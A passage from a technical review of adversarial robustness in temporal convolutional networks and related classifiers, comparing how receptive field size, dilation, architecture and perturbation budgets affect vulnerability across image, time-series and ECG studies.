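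## Whether a wider receptive field helps or hurts

Researchers disagree about whether a wide receptive field makes a network easier or harder to attack. It may expose each output to more of the attacker's changes, or it may supply more unaltered context, which would reduce the effect of those changes. Nearly all the evidence comes from image networks.

### How far a local change spreads

Suppose an attacker alters b consecutive steps, starting at step s. In a causal network with a receptive field of R steps, the output at step t depends on inputs t − R + 1 to t. The attack can therefore change only the outputs from step s to step s + b + R − 2, which is at most b + R − 1 outputs.

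For a series of T = 1,000 steps and a block of b = 10, a network with k = 3, dilations 1, 2 and 4, and one convolution per level has R = 15, so at most 24 outputs can change. With nine levels, R is 1,023, and the formula gives more outputs than the series has. If the block is at the start, all 1,000 outputs can change. A block from step 501 to step 510 can change only the 500 outputs from step 501 onwards, and a block at the end can change only ten, whatever R is.

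These counts show how many outputs change, not by how much. Suppose each output is the average of its R inputs, and the classifier averages the outputs. Raising one input by δ then raises R outputs by δ/R each. Apart from effects at the ends of the series, these changes sum to δ for any R, so widening the field spreads the same total change over more outputs and leaves the effect on the classifier's average the same.

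R therefore matters only if some part of the network can discount corrupted values. If the read-out does this, a smaller R helps because fewer outputs are corrupted. If the filters do it earlier, a larger R helps because each output has more clean inputs. With R = 15, up to 10 of the 15 inputs to an output could be altered, compared with 10 of up to 1,000 when R = 1,023.

A classifier that reads only the last time step's output has no other outputs to offset a corrupted one. In a 1,000-step series, a ten-step block placed at random can affect that output from 15 of its 991 possible positions when the receptive field R is 15 steps, and from all of them when R is 1,023. But an attacker who can choose the position will put the block near the end, where it can affect the output in either network.

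### A provable defence from small receptive fields

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses small receptive fields to guarantee that an image classifier resists certain attacks. In these attacks, the attacker can place one square patch anywhere in the image and set its pixels to any values. With a patch covering 3% of the pixels, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of ImageNet photographs.

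Xiang and colleagues give two reasons for this. Each local feature of the ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the photographs, so most features can respond to the patch. The network also averages its features, so a few extreme values can decide the label. When the researchers classified each image from single local features, the patch raised the error rate only from 59.9% to 84.4%, yet it fooled the whole network almost every time.

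Their defence starts with BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 that replaces many of its 3 × 3 kernels with 1 × 1 kernels. This shrinks the receptive field to 17 by 17 pixels. Each local feature then provides some evidence for each class, with negative values set to zero. Instead of averaging this evidence, the defence does the following for every class:

1. It slides a window over the features, as large as the region that one patch can corrupt.
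2. It finds the position where the window contains the most evidence for the class, and deletes that evidence.
3. It adds up the rest.

The prediction is the class with the highest total. For a patch p pixels wide, a receptive field r pixels wide and features s pixels apart, the window is (p + r − 1)/s features wide, rounded up. When s = 1, this has the same form as b + R − 1 in the time-series case.

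The guarantee follows from the deletion step. Suppose a wrong class has evidence t outside the corrupted region, and the attacker creates evidence e inside it. The defence deletes the window with the most evidence, which must contain at least e, so at most t remains. In the worst case for the right class, the patch erases the evidence in one window and the defence then deletes the remaining window with the most evidence. If the right class still scores highest for every possible patch position, no patch of that size can change the label.

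The same method could work for a TCN that adds up evidence over time. Suppose each of 1,000 outputs gives 1 unit of evidence for the right class and 0.8 units for the only other class. With b = 10 and R = 15, the window covers 24 outputs. The wrong class is left with at most 0.8 · 976 ≈ 781 units and the right class with at least 1,000 − 48 = 952, so the attack cannot change the label. In this example, the guarantee holds up to R = 157. With R = 1,023, the window covers every output, so no evidence is left.

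On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the BagNet version classified 95.0% of clean images correctly, and Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 86.7% of images against any patch covering 2% of the pixels. On full ImageNet, the figures were 54.6% and 26.0%. The guarantee doesn't apply to an attacker who changes the whole input slightly, because every output can then change, however small its receptive field.

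Counting outputs can also exaggerate the risk from a wide receptive field. Xiang and colleagues note that a feature responds far more strongly to the centre of its field than to the edges. TCNs have a similar imbalance because the middle of the field has many more paths to the output than the oldest step.

Still, distant changes can alter a network's predictions. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) describes attacks on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. In networks built to use wide context, perturbations at least 100 pixels from any moving object, such as a car, often changed the labels of those objects. A plainer fully convolutional network was much more robust. However, these networks differ in more than their receptive fields.

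### Dilation and kernel size in image classifiers

A more controlled comparison comes from Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, who changed one part of a ResNet-50 at a time. They trained each version on ImageNet photographs attacked with FGSM, then tested it with ten steps of PGD. These are the results for a budget of 4/255:

| Version | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
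|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel 3, dilation 1 (standard) | 25.6 | 56.1% | 30.4% | 54.3% |
| Dilation 2 | 25.6 | 53.0% | 28.4% | 53.6% |
| Dilation 3 | 25.6 | 52.1% | 28.0% | 53.7% |
| Kernel 5 | 45.7 | 56.7% | 32.8% | 57.8% |
| Kernel 7 | 75.9 | 59.7% | 34.7% | 58.1% |

Both dilation and larger kernels widen the receptive field, but dilation reduced robust accuracy and larger kernels increased it. Peng and colleagues suggest that a wider field always helps the attacker, but that larger kernels more than make up for this by adding parameters, which dilation does not do.

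The last column casts doubt on the first half of this explanation. Dilation lowered clean and robust accuracy almost in proportion, so the attack removed about the same share of each network's correct answers. At a budget of 2/255, 76% of correct answers survived at all three dilations.

The second half, about parameters, has better support. Peng and colleagues later enlarged an improved network to about 46 million parameters in three ways. Robust accuracy rose from 39.9% to 41.0% with larger kernels, 41.4% with more channels and 42.1% with more layers. When they enlarged the deepest of these networks to about 104 million parameters, kernels of size 7 lowered its robust accuracy to 40.7%, while extra channels raised it to 43.8%. Larger kernels were therefore the least effective use of additional parameters. A more direct test would narrow a kernel-7 network to the original's 25.6 million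 parameters.

Kernel size can also affect robustness by destabilising training. Shrinking the first layer's kernel from 7 to 5 reduced robust accuracy to 0.09% because the network had learned to resist only FGSM, so this result is weak evidence about receptive fields. *Robust Principles* (2023), a follow-up study, recommends particular ranges of depth and width, a convolutional first stage, and certain additions to the residual block, but none of its final principles covers dilation.

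Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, tested kernel size more thoroughly. They built networks with three stages, each using kernels of size 3, 5, 7 or 9, and trained all 64 combinations on attacked images. They then tested the networks on three datasets with four attacks. Larger kernels did not generally improve robustness, even though they added parameters.

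The results changed when Huang and colleagues enlarged the images. At 128 pixels per side, larger kernels made the networks noticeably more robust, especially on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. This may be because a kernel has to be wide relative to the patterns it detects, and enlarging an image stretches those patterns. In a time series, the effect of R may likewise depend mainly on how R compares with the length of the events that determine the label. All the networks were less robust on enlarged images than on the originals, as the square-root rule predicts.

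*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with much larger kernels can match or exceed vision transformers in robustness, including under adversarial attack. But it compares complete models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of kernel size.

### When a wider field helped

Optical flow networks estimate how far each part of a scene moves between two video frames. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, studied one called FlowNetC, which an attacker can disrupt with a printed patch. A patch covering 2.1% of the image, placed in the worst position, raised FlowNetC's average error, measured as the distance between the estimated and true motion, from 11.50 to 52.66 pixels.

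FlowNetC was vulnerable to patch attacks because its receptive field was narrow. It matches features between two frames, and each feature covers only 31 by 31 pixels. If the patch contains a repeating pattern, many positions look alike and the network can't reliably match them. A disc of black and white stripes raised the error to 46.12 without any optimisation. A wider field would include some of the scene around the patch, which would help distinguish these positions.

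Schrodi and colleagues widened the receptive field in two ways, one of which was dilation, at rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a rate of 8, the worst error under attack fell from 52.66 to 23.40. A patch of random noise produced an error of 23.32, so optimising the patch no longer gave the attacker much advantage. But the error without any attack rose 64%, from 11.50 to 18.81.

Their main approach, adding layers, worked better. With more layers, smaller kernels and an improved training method, the error was 9.95 without an attack and 13.08 with the striped disc in its worst position. Among the versions they tried, a wider field usually meant a smaller error under attack, but a network with 5 × 5 kernels and an 87-pixel field was less robust than one with 3 × 3 kernels and a 75-pixel field.

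They also ran the test in reverse on RAFT, a more robust network. They gave it FlowNetC's narrow feature extractor and removed a second extractor that supplies context. The worst error with the striped disc rose from 8.69 to 19.12, while the error without an attack rose only from 5.86 to 6.33. Either change alone had a much smaller effect under attack.

This protection applied only to patches. When the attacker could slightly change the whole image, an iterative version of FGSM greatly increased the errors of all the networks tested, including the redesigned FlowNetC.

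In rain removal, however, a wider field seemed to help against whole-image attacks. The task is to restore a photograph taken in rain. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied JORDER-E, a network whose blocks each contain three parallel convolutions with dilations 1, 2 and 3. They removed the dilated paths and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. These are the results on one dataset, Rain100H:

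| Dilations kept | Similarity without attack (maximum 1) | Similarity under attack | Signal-to-noise ratio under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.892 | 0.338 | 10.91 dB |
| 1 and 2 | 0.897 | 0.272 | 9.32 dB |
| 1 only | 0.896 | 0.265 | 9.19 dB |

Removing the dilated paths hardly affected image quality without an attack but reduced it under attack. However, every version's output was on average worse than the untreated rainy photographs, which had a signal-to-noise ratio of 12.05 dB.

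A second test avoids this problem. Yu and colleagues built a more robust network and trained it to resist attacks. Under the same attack, it reached 24.46 dB with its varied dilations and 22.08 dB without them. But removing a dilated path also removes its parameters, and they don't say how many the reduced networks had. In a separate test of recurrent blocks, they widened the smaller networks to keep the number of parameters roughly constant. A similar control here would replace each dilated path with an undilated one of the same size.

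### Type of attack and number of parameters

The results for wider receptive fields in these experiments were:

| What widened the field | Attack | Parameters | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilation in ResNet-50 | whole image | unchanged | worse | worse |
| Larger kernels in ResNet-50 | whole image | increased | better | better |
| Larger kernels, 64 combinations | whole image | increased | not reported | no general benefit |
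| Dilation in FlowNetC | patch | unchanged | much worse | much better |
| Dilated paths in rain removal | whole image | probably increased | about the same | better |

Whole-image attacks alone gave conflicting results, so the type of attack doesn't explain all the disagreement. The number of parameters helps explain those conflicts. A wider field helped against whole-image attacks only where the network also had, or probably had, more parameters. In the two experiments where the number of parameters stayed the same, a wider field made the network worse at its normal task.

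The two experiments with unchanged parameters used different types of attack, and dilation improved results only against the patch attack. This fits the idea that a wider receptive field helps when it covers some unaltered input. But the tasks also differ, so the two experiments can't establish this.

Even against patches, PatchGuard needs a narrow receptive field while FlowNetC benefits from a wide one, because the networks use their outputs differently. PatchGuard defends image classifiers, which need only one label and can therefore discard evidence from part of the image. FlowNetC estimates optical flow at every location, so it can't discard the outputs near a patch. Similarly, a TCN with a last-step read-out can't discard its last output, because its label depends on that output alone. A TCN that combines evidence from many steps could use PatchGuard's method, but plain averaging wouldn't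 be enough.

### The nearest evidence from time series

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, concluded that models that emphasise global information resist attacks better. They measured this by adding a penalty to the attack, based on the correlation between the original and altered series at different time lags, rather than through receptive fields. The penalty gives little weight to lags well below a chosen midpoint and full weight to longer ones.

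Li and colleagues trained InceptionTime on each of the 128 datasets in the 2018 UCR archive and attacked it with ten midpoints. The attack tended to succeed less often as the midpoint rose. They took this to mean that the network relies mainly on local patterns. But the midpoint is a setting of the attack, and InceptionTime's receptive field didn't change. Moving the midpoint may also change the penalty's weight relative to the attack's main objective, which would affect the success rate whatever the network relies on.

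The researchers then compared five complete models. Two of their attacks were PGD and SWAP, which pushes the prediction towards the model's second choice:

| Model | PGD success | SWAP success | Average size of successful SWAP changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 64.8% | 73.6% | 1.06 |
| LSTM-FCN | 63.9% | 72.6% | 1.15 |
| MACNN | 51.3% | 58.0% | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 86.9% | 90.7% | 0.50 |
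| TS2V | 50.8% | 65.1% | 1.36 |

Li and colleagues describe TS2V as the model that emphasises global information. It resisted attacks better than most of the others, but MACNN, a convolutional network with attention, was about as hard to fool. Each of five attacks was run with no defence, with added noise and with smoothing. In 10 of these 15 comparisons, the success rate was lower against MACNN than against TS2V. However, successful SWAP attacks needed larger changes against TS2V than against MACNN.

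The five models differ in architecture and training as well as in how much of a series they can use. Li and colleagues never varied the receptive field alone, so TS2V's results can't show that a wide field made it more robust.

Literature searches found no experiment on one-dimensional data that varies only the dilation and then attacks the network, possibly because few researchers were studying dilation in this setting. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024) notes that supervised deep learning on the UCR archive had made little use of dilated convolutions.

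*ROCKET* (2019) classifies time series with a large set of random convolutional kernels, and one of its tests changes only how the dilations are chosen. Dilation clearly improved accuracy, but the test didn't include attacks. Dilation had the opposite effect on ResNet-50, lowering clean accuracy, and robust accuracy fell with it. That image result may therefore be a poor guide to TCNs. Long series may need the wider receptive field that dilation provides, since *InceptionTime* also proposes that detecting long patterns requires one.

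The missing experiment would be easy to run on the 140-step heartbeats. A TCN with k = 3, four levels and two convolutions per level has R = 17 if every dilation is 1, and R = 61 if the dilations are 1, 2, 4 and 8, with the same number of parameters. With a last-step read-out and a limit on the change at each step, the first-order rule predicts that the attack would do roughly twice as much damage to the wider network, at least before training. With an averaging read-out, altering ten consecutive steps could change up to 26 of the 140 outputs in the narrow network and up to 70 in the wide one. Measuring clean accuracy too would show whether one version did better under attack only because it was a better classifier.

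## Temporal convolutional networks compared with other architectures under attack

The experiments on receptive fields mostly changed one part of a network at a time. Another approach is to train several architectures on the same task and attack all of them. This shows how vulnerable a TCN is compared with the alternatives an engineer might choose, but it can't show which part of a design causes a weakness.

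### Diagnosing faults in a simulated chemical plant

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Automated Control Systems*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) directly attacked a TCN trained to diagnose faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. The data contain 100 runs for each of 28 types of fault, and each run records 52 sensors at 2,000 time steps. A network takes the most recent 32 steps as input and classifies the plant's state at the final step as normal or as one of the 28 faults.

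The researchers compared the TCN with a GRU and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which here has two fully connected layers and reads all 32 · 52 = 1,664 values at once:

| Network | Parameters | Passes through the training data | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 151,935 | 10 | 89.9% |
| GRU | 204,565 | 5 | 90.7% |
| MLP | 3,452,949 | 20 | 88.7% |

The networks were deliberately given different sizes and training lengths to make them less alike, so any difference in robustness could come from size or training instead of architecture. The paper describes the TCN as causal and dilated but doesn't give its kernel size, dilations or read-out, so readers can't work out its receptive field from that description.

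The MLP's parameter count also raises doubt about how many faults the task includes. It exactly matches a network with 1,664 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 21 outputs, which would mean 20 faults plus the normal state, not 28.

Each network faced six attacks at budgets up to ε = 0.3, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The attacks were:

- random noise, which adds either ε or −ε to each value by chance
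- FGSM and PGD with full access to the network
- DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, also with full access, with their changes clipped to ε
- a surrogate attack, which transfers FGSM perturbations from a separate MLP trained on the target's inputs and outputs.

Accuracy under each attack was:

| Attack | TCN, ε = 0.03 | GRU, ε = 0.03 | MLP, ε = 0.03 | TCN, ε = 0.15 | GRU, ε = 0.15 | MLP, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
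| Random noise | 83% | 75% | 88% | 47% | 47% | 54% |
| FGSM | 49% | 50% | 54% | 37% | 38% | 48% |
| Surrogate FGSM | 52% | 53% | 54% | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| PGD | 47% | 48% | 49% | 36% | 26% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 51% | 46% | 50% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48% | 49% | 50% | 31% | 35% | 29% |

Most of the accuracy loss happens at very small perturbation budgets. At ε = 0.015, PGD cuts the TCN's accuracy from about 90% to 55%. Raising the budget twentyfold, to 0.3, lowers accuracy by only another 26 points.

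The surrogate attack was nearly as effective against the TCN as FGSM with full access, with resulting accuracies within 3 points of each other from ε = 0.03 upwards. The surrogate has no convolutions, so its perturbations can't have been designed around causality or dilation and must exploit something both networks learned from the data. This is better evidence of transfer to a TCN than the UCR results of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues.

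### How the three networks rank

A network is only as robust as its result against the strongest attack, and the strongest attack differed between networks. Taking the lowest accuracy at each budget gives:

| Budget | TCN | GRU | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 55% | 50% | 54% |
| 0.03 | 47% | 46% | 49% |
| 0.06 | 42% | 41% | 40% |
| 0.15 | 31% | 26% | 29% |
| 0.30 | 19% | 14% | 24% |

Under attack, the TCN's accuracy stays 1 to 5 points above the GRU's, while its rank relative to the MLP changes as the attack budget grows. If convolution made a network much more fragile, the TCN should have done clearly worse than both. The small gaps fit the first-order theory better, since all three networks take the same number of inputs. However, these results cover only one task, and Pozdnyakov and colleagues report a margin of error for the TCN on clean data (about 1 point) but none for the accuracies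 under attack.

The TCN was also unexceptional in the gesture experiment by Ding and colleagues, where BlackTreeS succeeded against it only slightly more often than against the five networks on average.

Ranking the architectures by PGD alone would have been misleading. The MLP's accuracy under PGD was 46% at every budget from 0.09 to 0.30, but the surrogate attack reduced it to 31% at 0.30. The surrogate's perturbations were within the same budget, so PGD had missed more harmful ones, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. PGD was also weaker than Carlini–Wagner against the TCN at this budget, leaving 29% accuracy compared with 19%.

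The Carlini–Wagner results for the MLP match the DeepFool results to two decimal places at all 11 budgets in the published table, which may be a copying error. The printed formula for the attack also compares the two labels' numerical values instead of their scores, which would leave gradient descent without a usable gradient. The code presumably uses scores, because the attack worked.

Under random noise at ε = 0.06, the MLP had 76% accuracy, compared with 55% for the TCN and 54% for the GRU. An engineer worried about faulty sensors might therefore prefer the MLP, although it is no safer than the other two against the strongest deliberate attacks of that size.

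The noise result is also hard to explain with a simple linear model. For a linear score with 1,664 equal weights, random-sign noise would need a budget about √1,664 ≈ 41 times the attacker's to have a similar effect. For the TCN, noise at 0.06 did as much damage as PGD at 0.015, a ratio of only 4. A linear score would give that ratio if it depended on about 16 of the values. The TCN may rely heavily on a few values, or PGD may have been far from the best possible attack.

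### A dilated encoder that lost little accuracy

In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, Kroll (2025) found that TS2Vec, a dilated network, seemed much harder to attack. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced the network in *TS2Vec*. It first learns features from unlabelled series. During training, it is given two overlapping sections of a series with about half the time steps hidden, and it learns to produce similar features for the same step in both. To classify a series, it takes the maximum of each feature over time, and a separately trained classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), turns those maxima into a label.

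Kroll attacked TS2Vec and two other self-supervised models, Series2Vec and TS-TCC, on all 128 datasets in the 2018 UCR archive, with ε = 0.1. The average accuracies were:

| Attack | TS2Vec | Series2Vec | TS-TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 72.4% | 68.6% |
| FGSM | 71.0% | 64.3% | 60.7% |
| BIM | 70.9% | 56.5% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 71.1% | 51.9% | 55.0% |
| Universal perturbation | 71.1% | 50.7% | 61.2% |
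| PGD on a separately trained TS2Vec | 71.0% | 61.4% | 55.1% |
| PGD on a separately trained TS-TCC | 70.6% | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| PGD on a separately trained Series2Vec | 71.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |

TS2Vec lost at most about 8% of its accuracy on average. Kroll attributes this to TS2Vec's training method, which compares features at several time scales. The three models differ in both architecture and training, so the experiment can't show whether dilation helped.

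TS2Vec isn't a TCN in the sense used here, because it isn't causal. Feofanov, Tai and colleagues (2026) describe its convolutions, based on the released code, in *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification*. TS2Vec has 11 residual blocks, each with two convolutions of kernel size 3, and the dilations double from 1 to 1,024. The padding is the same on both sides, so each kernel covers later steps as well as earlier ones. The receptive field is 1 + 2 · 2 · 2,047 = 8,189 steps, about half of them after the current step. For a 500-step engine recording, every output can depend on the whole series.

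The SVM makes the white-box results harder to interpret. Yue and colleagues used one with a radial basis function kernel, which scores a feature vector z by its distance from certain training examples z_i:

score(z) = Σ a_i · exp(−γ‖z − z_i‖²) + b.

This function has a gradient, but standard SVM software usually doesn't provide it, so an attacker has to code the calculation separately or use a substitute classifier. Kroll writes each attack in terms of the gradient of a loss but doesn't say which loss, or how the gradient passes through the SVM. If the attacks used a substitute classifier, they were transfer attacks.

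Two results suggest that the attacks on TS2Vec were weak. PGD and BIM take many steps but did no more damage than FGSM, which takes one. Perturbations computed on a TS-TCC model did slightly more damage than any white-box attack.

The universal perturbation also did as well as PGD, although it was the same for every series in a dataset. An evolutionary search built it by combining candidates and keeping those that changed the most labels on a small set of other series. A perturbation tailored to each series should do better, as it did in Rathore and colleagues' tests. The loss on TS2Vec might be roughly what any perturbation of this size would cause, but Kroll didn't include random noise for comparison.

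The SVM can't be the whole explanation, because Series2Vec had the same type of SVM and still lost 20.5 points under PGD. Even there, though, the universal perturbation did slightly better than PGD. For TS-TCC, Kroll suggests that the gradients were misleading. Its accuracy was 63.2% under BIM and 55.0% under PGD, which differs mainly in starting from a random point. The gap would make sense if the gradients were least useful at the original series.

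Other results suggest that TS2Vec is less robust than the average implies. Li and colleagues, who according to Kroll tested the same model, found that PGD succeeded against it about half the time, though they used different attack settings, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In Kroll's results, PGD reduced TS2Vec's accuracy from 75% to 43% on a dataset of chlorine concentrations, while accuracy on ItalyPowerDemand stayed at 95%.

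Kroll's TS2Vec was also less accurate than expected before any attack. Feofanov and colleagues report 82.1% accuracy on the same archive for the original design with an SVM, 5.4 points higher than Kroll's clean accuracy. This gap is nearly as large as the accuracy lost to the attacks. Part of it may be because Kroll set aside 15% of each training set for the attacker.

Feofanov and colleagues' results also offer a way around the SVM problem. TS2Vec reached 81.4% accuracy with logistic regression instead of an SVM, a loss of less than one point on clean data. Logistic regression has a simple gradient, so a researcher could attack the whole classifier directly.

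### Transformers and recurrent layers

Souza Leite, Mauranen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-Based Approaches for Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, compared transformers with networks that combine convolutional and recurrent layers. The networks used wearable and other sensors to identify activities such as walking or opening a door. The only attack was FGSM, with ε = 0.01 on data scaled to unit variance. The table shows the loss in weighted F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines false alarms and missed cases, in percentage points:

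| Network | Main components | Opportunity, high-level activities | Average of five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResBiLSTM | convolutional and recurrent | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| InnoHAR | convolutional and recurrent | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| ViT | transformer | 39.1 | 5.0 |
| CA-ViT | transformer | 30.2 | 4.2 |
| TEHAR | transformer and convolutional | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| RetNet | related to a transformer, with one convolutional layer | 8.8 | 2.7 |

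Souza Leite and colleagues conclude that transformers are easier to attack, especially those without convolutional or recurrent layers. Most of their evidence comes from one of the six tasks. On the other five, the differences are small, and RetNet lost slightly less performance than both the convolutional and recurrent networks.

That task also has the largest input. Each window has 61,440 values (256 steps of 240 channels), compared with at most 4,256 in the other tasks. The square-root rule predicts about 3.8 times as much damage as on the next largest input, which comes from the same dataset but is labeled for simpler activities. ViT's loss was 6.2 times as large and ResBiLSTM's only 1.7 times, so architecture may affect how quickly vulnerability grows with input size. But the two tasks also have different labels, which could explain some of the contrast.

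Two tasks with inputs of the same size can differ greatly in vulnerability. PAMAP2, one of the other activity datasets, has windows of 32 steps and 52 channels, the same as the chemical plant data. On PAMAP2, FGSM lowered ResBiLSTM's accuracy by 1.9 points at ε = 0.01. On the chemical plant data, it lowered the TCN's accuracy by about 33 points and the GRU's by about 36 at ε = 0.015. The budgets and measures of accuracy differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap. How clearly the sensors separate the classes seems to matter more here than input size or the choice of network.

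Training can affect robustness as much as architecture does. Souza Leite and colleagues retrained the transformers with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly. On the high-level activities, this reduced the drop in CA-ViT's score under attack from 30.2 to 17.5 points but increased RetNet's from 8.8 to 12.7.

A study of radar recordings allows a closer comparison between convolutional and recurrent processing over time. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) trained three networks to recognise hand gestures from 50 radar frames. Two used convolutions across both space and time, while the third used convolutions only within each frame and an LSTM to combine the frames. None was a TCN, and the inputs were image sequences instead of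 one-dimensional series.

The attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label within one second. With full access, BIM succeeded every time against all three networks. The median Euclidean size of the change was 0.79 for the smaller convolutional network, 0.19 for the larger one and 0.26 for the network with an LSTM. The two convolutional networks thus differed by a factor of about four, and the recurrent network fell between them. Carlini–Wagner succeeded in 84% of attempts against the recurrent network, compared with 97% and 99% against the convolutional networks, but the time limit makes large, slow networks like the recurrent one harder to attack.

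Ozbulak and colleagues also found an attack that leaves the gesture unchanged and alters only the padding at the end of recordings shorter than 50 frames. It produced the attacker's chosen label in 84% and 74% of attempts against the convolutional networks, and in 78% against the recurrent one. A TCN with a last-step read-out could be especially vulnerable, because the padding fills the steps closest to its final output. If the padding were longer than the receptive field, that output would depend only on the padding.

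Galib and Bashyal compared seven networks on the brain recordings described earlier, and the networks' ranking changed with the attack. The ordinary convolutional network kept the most accuracy under FGSM, a stacked LSTM under PGD (67%), and a network that uses convolutions inside an LSTM under BIM (75%). BIM seems to have been as poorly configured as PGD, since it did less damage than FGSM to all seven networks. The results therefore can't show which architecture is safest.

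TCNs used for forecasting are also vulnerable. In *Photovoltaic Generation Forecast*, Santana, Silva and colleagues attacked a TCN and an LSTM that predicted solar power 24 hours ahead. They crafted the attack with FGSM on a simple substitute model at ε = 0.2, and it increased the TCN's error by 78% and the LSTM's by 57%.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to train every network on the same series, with the same scaling and padding, and match the number of input values that can affect the label. Otherwise, a TCN with a short receptive field and a last-step read-out might look more robust than a GRU only because it uses less of the input.

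The networks being compared should have similar numbers of parameters and use the same regularisation and normalisation. They should also have similar clean accuracy, or the comparison should include only series that every network classifies correctly without an attack. Otherwise, a weak classifier can appear robust because it makes few correct predictions for an attack to change.

The norm and the budget must be the same for every network, but the other attack settings can differ. A real attacker would choose the step size and number of steps that work best against each target, so using identical settings could favour one architecture. Researchers should also test a range of budgets, because rankings can change with the budget, as they did for the TCN and the MLP in the chemical plant.

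The comparison should test each network against PGD with several random starts, an attack that doesn't use gradients, and perturbations transferred from the other networks. A series should count as robustly classified only if the network labels it correctly under every attack. A few checks can reveal a weak attack. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM, white-box attacks should lower it more than transferred ones, and both should lower it clearly more than random noise. Accuracy should also approach zero once the perturbation budget is large enough.

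Testing causality alone would be simpler, because the PyPI implementation can switch from causal to symmetric padding without changing the kernel size, dilations or number of parameters. Both versions should average their outputs over time. If the symmetric network used only the last time step, almost half of its receptive field would lie beyond the end of the series. With a receptive field of R = 61 steps, its output would depend on only 31 real values.

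The TCN and GRU in the chemical plant differed by only 1 to 5 points under the strongest attacks, a gap that could easily come from chance differences between training runs. Researchers should repeat the training several times with different random starting weights to check whether it does.

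## Which changes to a time series count as small

Networks can be compared fairly only under the same attack budget, but researchers disagree about how to measure that budget. Nearly all the attacks described so far limit the change at each time step to ε, a rule taken from research on images. Critics propose limits that suit signals better, based on smoothness, summary statistics, timing or what a sensor could plausibly record. None of the networks in the experiments below is a TCN, though several are other one-dimensional convolutional networks.

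### The objection to a per-step limit, and the reply

A limit on how much each value in a series may change can rule out changes that people consider small and allow ones they would notice. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the series (0, 1, 0, 0) records a brief event. If the event arrives one step late, the series becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). A person might well treat the two as the same, but two values have changed by 1, ten times the limit. Alternately adding and subtracting 0.1 stays within the limit, but on a smooth heart trace it produces a sawtooth that a cardiologist would notice.

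Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, add that a change within the limit can turn a series into a real member of another class, in which case the network's new label would be correct. Some evidence for this comes from Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*. On the activity dataset WISDM, they found series from different classes within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other, while FGSM and PGD needed an ε of at least 2 to fool the network on more than 70% of series. But those are the closest pairs, and a typical series may be much further from the other classes.

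The simple limit is easy to compute and sets every network the same test. Even a visible change can leave the correct label unchanged. In *ECGadv*, three cardiologists labelled 12 heart recordings and three altered versions of each. One version came from an attack that kept the Euclidean change small. This attack tends to add rows of small peaks that a heart would almost never produce. The cardiologists still gave every altered recording the same label as its original, and thought instrument noise might have caused the changes. The network's new labels were therefore real errors, at least in this small sample. Noticeable noise also matters less in an automated system, because there may be no person checking the recordings.

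### Smoothed changes to heart recordings

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, removed the jagged noise by building smoothing into the attack. Their target was a 13-layer convolutional network that sorts recordings of 9 to 60 seconds into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. The attacker chooses a list of values θ, one per time step and each between −ε and ε, and adds a smoothed version of it to the recording:

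X′ = X + (1/5) · (θ∗K₁ + θ∗K₂ + … + θ∗K₅).

Each θ∗K averages neighbouring values of θ, with weights that follow a bell curve. The five kernels cover 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 steps, and at 300 samples per second the longest spans about 0.06 seconds. PGD then adjusts θ instead of X′ to find a θ that still works after smoothing, because smoothing a finished perturbation could destroy its effect.

The smoothed attack changed the label of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. They correctly picked out the altered recording in 95% of pairs made with ordinary PGD, but in only 62% of pairs made with the smoothed attack, where guessing would give 50%.

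*ECGadv* measures smoothness differently, by the variance of the steps between neighbouring values of the perturbation:

variance of (δ₂ − δ₁, δ₃ − δ₂, …, δ_T − δ_(T−1)).

One measure of the size of a change is zero for a uniform shift or a steady ramp and large for a sawtooth. Online workers compared pairs of altered recordings, one made with this measure and one with Euclidean distance, and judged the first closer to the original in 81% of trials. Attacks using either measure produced the attacker's chosen label in at least 95% of attempts for every pair of classes.

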